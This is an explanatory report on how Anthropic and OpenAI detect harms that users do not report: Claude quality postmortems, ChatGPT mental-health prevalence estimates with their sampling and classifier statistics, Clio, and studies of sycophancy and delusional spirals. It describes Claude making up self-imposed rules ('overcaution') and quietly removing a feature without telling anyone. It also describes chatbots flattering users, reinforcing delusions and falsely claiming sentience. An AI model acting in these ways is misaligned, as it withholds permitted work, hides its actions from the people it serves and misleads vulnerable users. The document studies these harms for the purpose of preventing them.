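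Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time was lost to the restriction. Engineers could have found at least two of the faults without reading anyone's messages. A record of each request's length and the server that handled it would show misrouting, and a simple program can count Thai characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also has tools for analysing conversations in bulk while hiding sensitive details.

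When engineers do need the text of a conversation, they can ask for it. A user who presses thumbs-down or types the "/bug" command in Claude Code chooses to share the problem, which seems a fair compromise for faults that annoy people. The case for engineers reading conversations that nobody has reported is stronger when users do not recognise the harm, but this is also more intrusive because those conversations are often the most private.

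### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations that could better tell a working system from a broken one. It said it would run quality checks continuously on live systems, where they could catch errors such as the misrouting. It also planned better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

The last of these deals most directly with triage, because it would help staff trace a complaint to its cause. But Anthropic gave no deadline and no measure of success, such as how long it should take to confirm or rule out a suspected fault.

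### The same problem in 2026

Within months, users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced weeks of complaints to three overlapping changes. The reports had once more been "challenging to distinguish from normal variation", and at first neither staff's own use of the product nor the evaluations reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms differed widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on.

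This time the fault was in Claude Code, the software around the model. The servers were working properly, and Anthropic says it could confirm that immediately. The checks it promised in 2025 may have helped, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
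- On 16 April it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions. A broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic made the first change on purpose, and users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic took a month to reverse the change. This was hardly a triage failure, because the warning reached people who could act on it, but for a while they gave more weight to speed.

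The second bug led to a triage failure much like those of 2025. It made Claude forgetful and, Anthropic believes, also used up customers' usage limits faster, which led to two kinds of complaint that seemed unrelated. Staff could not easily reproduce the bug because of two unrelated internal experiments, one of which suppressed it in most of their sessions. Several code reviews and automated tests had also missed it. Anthropic's newest model, Opus 4.7, later found the bug when given the code and the related code it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not.

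Some users had supplied much better evidence than a thumbs-down. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, describes a widely shared analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo argued that Claude had moved away from a "research-first" approach that began with reading files. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, thanked her for the detail and said that one recent change hid Claude's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself. That could be true without explaining the complaint, since Anthropic later found that a different change had been deleting earlier reasoning.

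Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early messages implied users were largely to blame, and that some customers felt "gaslit" and cancelled. She also cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Kennedy's figure and Anthropic's 3% measure different things, so neither refutes the other. A drop in quality can also become a safety problem, because, as Kennedy warned, novices would miss the flaws and put seriously defective code into use.

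Anthropic said it was able to find the faults because people had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. It promised that more staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, that it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the tool's system prompt, and that it would introduce riskier changes gradually. These measures suited the 2026 faults well, as the 2025 measures had suited the earlier ones. But the first round of fixes had not solved the general problem that Anthropic struggles to connect a vague complaint to a particular change.

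### When the company limits its own model

Anthropic denied degrading its models on purpose in both postmortems. In 2025 it said it did not do so because of demand or server load, and in April 2026 it wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Two months later it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers about advanced AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

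Hidden limits make triage harder because a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer will report it as a fault, while one who encounters a real fault may suspect a hidden limit. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes how users accused Claude of sabotaging their work in November 2026. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied this and said that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He also said that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills when training its newer model, Fable 5.2.

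A poor answer about AI research could therefore come from that training, from a rule Claude had invented or from an ordinary mistake, and all three would look much the same to the user. Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review and remove its own rules, but that only helps people who know something is wrong. In one of the November complaints, the head of a dating company said Claude had agreed to add a racial filter to the product, then removed it without telling anyone.

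## Counting rare mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT conversations

Claude's users complained because they could tell that something was wrong, but people who are becoming delusional often can't tell. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 reports. Of the 90 reports about someone else, 60% describe a loss of insight, compared with 22% of the 95 that people made about themselves. To find out how common such cases are, a company has to look through conversations that nobody has complained about.

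### OpenAI's estimates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of three problems: psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated, driven state); suicidal planning; and an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Altman had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and the table uses that figure to convert the rates into numbers of people.

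| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

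Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows overlap and do not add up to three million people. They also cover only a single week. The number over a year is probably much higher, since different people have crises at different times, but OpenAI gives no annual figure. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate for psychosis and mania had stayed the same, at least 630,000 people a week would be in that group.

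The share of messages is lower than the share of users because even people in crisis write mostly about other things. If the average user sends *m* messages a week, the two rates for psychosis and mania imply that each affected person sends about 0.0001*m* ÷ 0.0007, or *m*/7, messages a week that show signs of either. If *m* is 21, that is three messages. A reviewer who read a few of that person's messages at random could easily see nothing unusual.

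### How OpenAI defined and measured the signs

OpenAI describes a five-step process. Staff define the kinds of potential harm, then begin to measure them with test conversations, real conversations and user research. They check their definitions and policies with outside experts, then retrain the model or change the product. Finally, they measure again to see whether the change worked. As described, this is a complete feedback loop, and it can start without a complaint.

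OpenAI's definitions are in detailed guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the signs to look for in a conversation and how the model should respond. The mental health taxonomy also includes milder signs, such as isolated delusions, but the published estimate covers only emergencies. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases. Under the taxonomy for emotional reliance, the problem is an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that damages the user's relationships, well-being or obligations, not enjoyment of a chat in itself.

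More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 answers from different models and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. That is only moderate agreement, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. This rate also doesn't measure how reliably anyone can recognise psychosis in a chat, because the clinicians were judging the models' answers. OpenAI gives no agreement rate for the labels behind its prevalence estimates.

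The company calls the numbers its "current best estimates" and warns that they may change materially and that later measurements may not be comparable. It also points out that when a condition is this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result.

### What OpenAI had been looking for

Until 2025, OpenAI had no estimates of how often mental-health emergencies appeared in ChatGPT conversations. Its investigators were still looking for fraud, influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. In all three cases the user is doing something wrong, so a team set up to catch those users would have had little reason to read the chats of someone the product was harming.

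OpenAI staff had known about the risk for years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. At the time, customers of Replika, an app built on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was foreseen".

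OpenAI and MIT's study of heavy users had little immediate effect on the product. The researchers published it in March 2025, the month Altman received the strange emails. They suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed for months. Those doubts may have been fair, but a break reminder is a small precaution that OpenAI could have tested while it gathered better evidence.

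OpenAI analysed the sample of conversations behind the 0.07% figure only after it released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025. It has also started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Suitable tools existed by that autumn. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged that May.

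### How much someone would have to read

Suppose that a share *p* of users show signs of a crisis and a reviewer picks *n* users at random. The chance of picking nobody in crisis is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

At 0.07%, the reviewer needs to check about 4,300 users and read enough of each person's week to recognise the signs. At 0.01%, the reviewer needs about 30,000 messages. By the same rule, someone who checks 1,000 random users and finds no cases can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which at ChatGPT's size could still mean 2.4 million people.

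Measuring the rate of these emergencies requires reading far more conversations than finding one example does. A company would need a random sample of about 550,000 users to estimate a rate of 0.07% to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence.

The sampled messages also need to be independent, and messages from the same person are not. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from just 19 people. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82 because a few conversations were very long. Each person's chats averaged more than 20,000 messages, so a sample of 30,000 drawn without regard to who wrote them could come from only two people.

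### Why most flags are false

No company can have people read half a million users' chats every time it wants a new estimate, so it needs a classifier. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be good for a subject this ambiguous. Those two figures are invented, but the base rates are OpenAI's.

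| One million of | True cases | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages (0.01%) | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Users (0.07%) | 700 | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |

The classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and there are 9,999 harmless messages for every true case. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.991% for half the flagged messages to be true cases. OpenAI makes the same point using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

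Across 800 million users, this classifier would flag about 8.5 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would require nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's team seems to be much smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

False alarms can also ruin an estimate. In the example, the classifier flags 1.0089% of messages. An analyst who knows that it flags exactly 1% of harmless messages can subtract the false alarms, adjust for the missed cases and recover the true rate of 0.01%. But if the analyst assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.99%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.021%, and at 1.01% it falls below zero. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases, but it publishes neither its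 error rates nor a range around its estimates. The true figure could therefore be several times higher or lower than 0.07%.

### Why averages and small trials hide rare harms

An average can rise while a few people are badly hurt. Suppose an update makes 99.93% of users one point happier on a 100-point scale and leaves the other 0.07% worse off by 50 points. Average happiness still rises by 0.96 points.

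Counting crises directly in an A/B test is better, but the test has to be large. If an update doubled the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, from 0.07% to 0.14%, the company would need about 34,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, even with a perfect detector. To detect a one-fifth rise, it would need more than 600,000 in each. If it simply compared flags from the imperfect classifier above, a doubling of true cases would raise the share of flagged users only from 1.06% to 1.12%, and the company would need about 440,000 users in each group to detect it.

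When GPT-5.1 seemed to do slightly worse on emotional reliance, OpenAI had good reason to say that its A/B test was too small to confirm this. But the lack of a statistically significant difference in such a small test is very weak evidence of safety. OpenAI can run the test for longer, but that exposes more people to the version it suspects is worse.

OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations chosen to be difficult. On the mental health set, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% with the August version of GPT-5 to 92% with the October version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff built the set around cases that existing models were handling badly. This lowered the August score, and some of the improvement might have appeared on those cases even if the model had not become better in general. The test is still useful for comparing later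 versions because it produces enough failures to count, but it can't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

### Searching where cases are more likely

A company can read fewer chats by sampling more heavily where it expects to find cases. Suppose the heaviest 1% of users include half of all the people with signs of psychosis or mania. The rate in that group would be 3.5%, and a reviewer would need to check only about 86 users, instead of 4,300, for a 95% chance of seeing a case. To estimate the overall rate, the company would weight each group's rate by its share of all users. It would still need a random sample of everyone else, both to estimate the other half of the cases and to check its assumption about heavy users.

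Staged review makes better use of people's time. A fast classifier screens every message, a slower and more capable model checks the flagged ones, and people read what remains. If a second stage with the same accuracy checked the 10,089 flagged messages in the earlier example, it would pass on 81 true cases and about 100 false ones. Nearly half the flags would then be correct, but the two stages together would miss 19 of the 100 true cases. This assumes that the stages make independent mistakes, which is optimistic, since both could wrongly flag a novelist's dialogue for a deluded character. The company would also need to read some unflagged messages to learn what the first stage misses.

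OpenAI already uses parts of this approach. Its alignment blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations for faults in the model's behaviour. The judges have found some that users complained about, some that showed only in a change of tone, and some that users apparently couldn't perceive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets ChatGPT alert a friend or relative the user has chosen in advance, so it does nothing for people who have not named anyone. An automated system looks for signs of serious self-harm risk, and a small team of trained reviewers then judges whether the situation is serious.

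Scoring users instead of messages helps because delusions develop over time. Suppose the classifier scores each day's chats as a whole, with the same accuracy as before. After one flagged day, the chance that the user is in trouble is about 6%. After a second, it would be about 85% if the errors on the two days were independent. They often won't be, because the novelist will probably still be writing the same book. The company must also not flag a user because of a single flagged message, since with a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

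In May 2026 OpenAI began using "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat, as described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. They do not yet cover psychosis or mania, and they are meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, not to count people at risk. They also require OpenAI to keep records of users in crisis, which it says it stores for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns.

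### Outside checks in 2026

The estimates are OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot reproduce them. Raicu quotes a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them. In the subtitle of its October post, OpenAI announced a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. But the prevalence figures hardly seem flattering, since they led to headlines about hundreds of thousands of people in crisis, and a company that cared only about its image could have left them out.

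Researchers have tried to check OpenAI's figures with other data. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that real people explicitly sought help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of conversations, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way. Neither figure measures psychosis, so neither confirms or refutes OpenAI's. The gap between them shows how much an estimate can depend on a definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies report crises, requests for clinical help and general emotional conversations separately.

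The higher figure, 4.90%, may also include false alarms. McBain and colleagues tested their classifier on 370 conversations labelled by people and found a specificity of 95%. At that rate, it would flag about 5% of conversations in a collection with no mental health content. The number of false alarms in the higher figure is unknown because the label they tested may not match the broad definition exactly. The published margin of error, 4.84–4.95%, accounts only for sampling error.

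Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support vary even more. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. They estimated 27% but said that inconsistent definitions and data made any figure uncertain.

An advantage of medical records is that a clinician has seen the patient. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 people (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use had apparently worsened. It is probably a coincidence that this figure is similar to OpenAI's, though they write that it "converges with" OpenAI's evidence. Theirs is a share of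 patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of messages and its 0.07% is a share of users in one week. Clinicians who never asked about chatbots would also have missed cases.

There is better outside evidence on whether the models have improved. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for older models including GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's claim that its later models respond better, but simulations can't measure how many real people are affected.

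Properly checking prevalence would require access to real conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology, writes that researchers in many fields find such data frustratingly hard to get. One compromise is for outsiders to write the questions and the company to run them on its own data, as Anthropic has tried with Claude. If OpenAI did the same, researchers could apply their own definitions of psychosis to a sample of ChatGPT conversations without seeing who wrote them.

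### Signs, diagnoses and causes

Apparent signs of a mental-health emergency in a chat can be misleading, because the person may be writing fiction, describing a relative or joking. A clinician would normally want to ask questions before making a diagnosis, so OpenAI refers only to "possible signs". The count can also miss people, since someone can be psychotic and use ChatGPT only for recipes. Mental health professionals interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range describes how many people might be vulnerable, and the rate of visible crises in any one week could be much lower.

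The estimates also can't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, since some users would be psychotic or suicidal without it. In the Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new ones in three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so chatbots may have mattered most early in the illness. The researchers say their study design cannot establish causation.

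A person planning suicide needs a good answer and perhaps help from another person, whatever the cause, and 1.2 million people a week is reason enough to build that response. The cause matters more when a company has to decide whether a particular model is making people ill. OpenAI could get closer to an answer by running its current classifiers on a sample of chats from before, during and after the April 2025 update, if it still has those chats. Comparing randomly assigned groups from past A/B tests would be better still, because the groups should have contained similar numbers of people who were already unwell.

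## Searching Claude conversations for harms that users do not report

OpenAI's estimates cover emergencies that a clinician would recognise. Chatbots can also cause less obvious harm, for example by persuading someone that a loyal friend is against them, or by writing a break-up message that the sender later regrets. Few users would report either as a fault in the product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), published in January 2026, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for such harms. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic.

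### How Clio groups conversations

The search relied on Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a tool that lets Anthropic's staff see patterns in how people use Claude without reading their chats. A model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out private details. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar embeddings. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still includes private information. Analysts browse what remains, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

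Unlike an ordinary classifier, Clio doesn't need anyone to decide in advance what to look for. In one case it grouped many requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but they came from a network of accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers and found that the classifiers were flagging combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

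Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it identified the right broad category 94% of the time, though real conversations are probably messier. Its main weakness is that it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is little use for detecting a single extreme case. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

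*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) applies Clio to millions of conversations to find out what kinds of work people use Claude for. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's privacy protections are heuristic and proposes an alternative with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries.

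### What the researchers looked for

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might mislead them about whether they are suited to other work, or get them to put salary ahead of the creative fulfilment they really care about. It might write a cover letter that misrepresents their motives, which they send unchanged.

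A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They note that a doctor has the same potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely, and some of these users may have received good advice that they were happy to follow.

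The sample came from ordinary consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dimensions. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counted as severe. For actions, a user asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, while a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life counted as severe. The table gives the approximate rates Anthropic published.

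| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Rates were also higher among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

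### How far to trust the labels

The researchers compared Opus 4.5's severity ratings with human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The initial filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the study missed at least a tenth of them. False alarms could matter more, as with OpenAI's estimates. If Opus wrongly found severe potential to distort beliefs in just 0.04% of harmless conversations, about half of its severe labels for that harm would be wrong.

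Some errors are visible in the results. One classifier looked for users who treated Claude as an authority, for instance by calling it "Master". It also picked up users who made Claude call *them* "Master", and these cases were the second most common of the five kinds of relationship it found. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise count.

They also looked for signs that potential harm had become actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote and then told it things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They think all these figures are probably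 too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But the signs come only from what users typed, and nobody interviewed the users or checked what had happened to them.

### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the rise continued for months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

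The rise could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have the potential for harm and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the number of basic mistakes, users rate only 800 conversations, and the share with potential for harm rises from 5% to 6.25% even though the number is still 50. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, but they can't tell which explanation is right. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, which is another reason to doubt that the models alone caused the increase.

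### How users rated these conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general, whether the potential harm concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Signs of actual harm lowered the ratings for only some kinds of harm. Approval fell well below the average when users seemed to have made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their own values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs and appeared to have acted on them.

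This contrast partly results from how the classifiers found the cases. They often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret, and a user who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is likely to press thumbs-down. A user who sent a message Claude had written and was pleased with the result would usually not have counted. The study therefore doesn't show that people generally come to dislike advice after following it. Similarly, remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" helped to identify distorted beliefs, and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-up. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer a user liked or whether the user would have liked a more careful one just as much.

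Even if it is unclear why users approve of potentially harmful conversations more often than others, the pattern is a problem for a company that relies on complaints. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations, of which 5,000 have serious potential for harm, and they approve of 85% of the potentially harmful ones and 80% of the rest. A team that reads only the conversations with a thumbs-down will find 750 potentially harmful ones among 19,750, or 3.8%. If the team picked from all the rated conversations at random, 5% would be potentially harmful, so hiring more people to read complaints would not help much.

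A company that also uses thumbs-up clicks as a training reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training might do this. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers left the share of disempowering replies about the same, so the preference model did little to discourage them, though it did not favour them as strongly as users' clicks would suggest.

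### Experiments on flattering advice

Sharma and colleagues only observed conversations, so they could not show that Claude's answers changed anyone's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly assigning people to flattering or critical advice.

The first test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

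The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

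| Flattering advice compared with critical advice | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

After critical advice, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in messages they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% after flattering advice. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the conversations about real conflicts, they also trusted the flattering chatbot 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

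These experiments are stronger evidence than the Claude ratings because people were randomly assigned the advice they received. However, the experiments had no neutral advice for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as support, so they compared flattery with outright disapproval. The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the real conflicts, the chatbot supported or criticised people regardless of who was at fault, so some who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The evidence that flattery did harm is clearer for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had already judged the person to be wrong. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single session and did not follow up to see whether anyone made peace.

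### Harm that builds up over a long conversation

An experiment with eight rounds of chat can't show what happens over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the chats of 19 people. They or their families shared the logs after what they described as psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of the 19 came through a support group, and one had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

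The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots say, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had Gemini 3 apply them to every message. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. A reviewer who saw only one such remark could take it for encouragement and would have little reason to step in. After thousands of similar remarks, some users believed that they had made historic discoveries or awakened a conscious machine.

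After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, and it was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The chatbot's words may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to it may have talked for longer. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so the researchers couldn't check how often the same messages appear in long conversations that end well.

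Checks of the automated labels show why a person should confirm the serious ones. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the human majority 77.9% of the time. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that it had marked as suicidal.

A follow-up, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), examines who was driving the false beliefs in logs that also come from 19 people. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, and the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This makes sense because a chatbot bases each answer on the conversation so far, including its own mistakes. Starting a new chat might therefore help, but some people undo the benefit. One participant in the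 original study had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality and then pasted it into several new conversations.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern within single conversations with Claude. The potential to distort beliefs, where present, usually grew as the conversation went on, while the potential to distort value judgements or actions more often stayed level. But they analysed each conversation separately. The 19 people in the log study averaged about 250 conversations each, so a study that followed Claude users from one chat to the next might find considerably more.

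### Four reasons users stay silent

Some users don't report a harmful answer because they like it at the time. A company could ask them about it a few weeks later, once they know how the advice turned out. Someone who regretted sending a message could then say so, even if they had originally pressed thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues make a related recommendation that training account for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

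Asking users again won't help if they don't know that the answer was harmful. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", about as often as those who used the critical one. Labelling advice as AI-generated doesn't seem to be enough either. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. Someone other than the user has to find these cases by comparing what the chatbot said with the facts.

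Other users are harmed so gradually that they have no single answer to complain about. Automated checks can also miss gradual harm. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying behaviour user by user, which would catch more but would also mean tracking what a person confides over many months. This is much more intrusive than checking one message and needs stricter limits on who can see the results.

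Finally, the user may not be the person harmed. In the Claude conversations, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people were thinking, and Claude sometimes labelled users' partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing only one side. Some of those labels will have been accurate, and the advice to leave will have protected someone. When a label was wrong, the partner had no conversation to rate and may never have known that a chatbot was involved. A report form open to people who don't use the product would help a little, although the company could hardly tell a former partner what the user had written. Testing the model on one-sided accounts of conflicts, as Cheng and colleagues did, avoids that problem because it involves no private messages.

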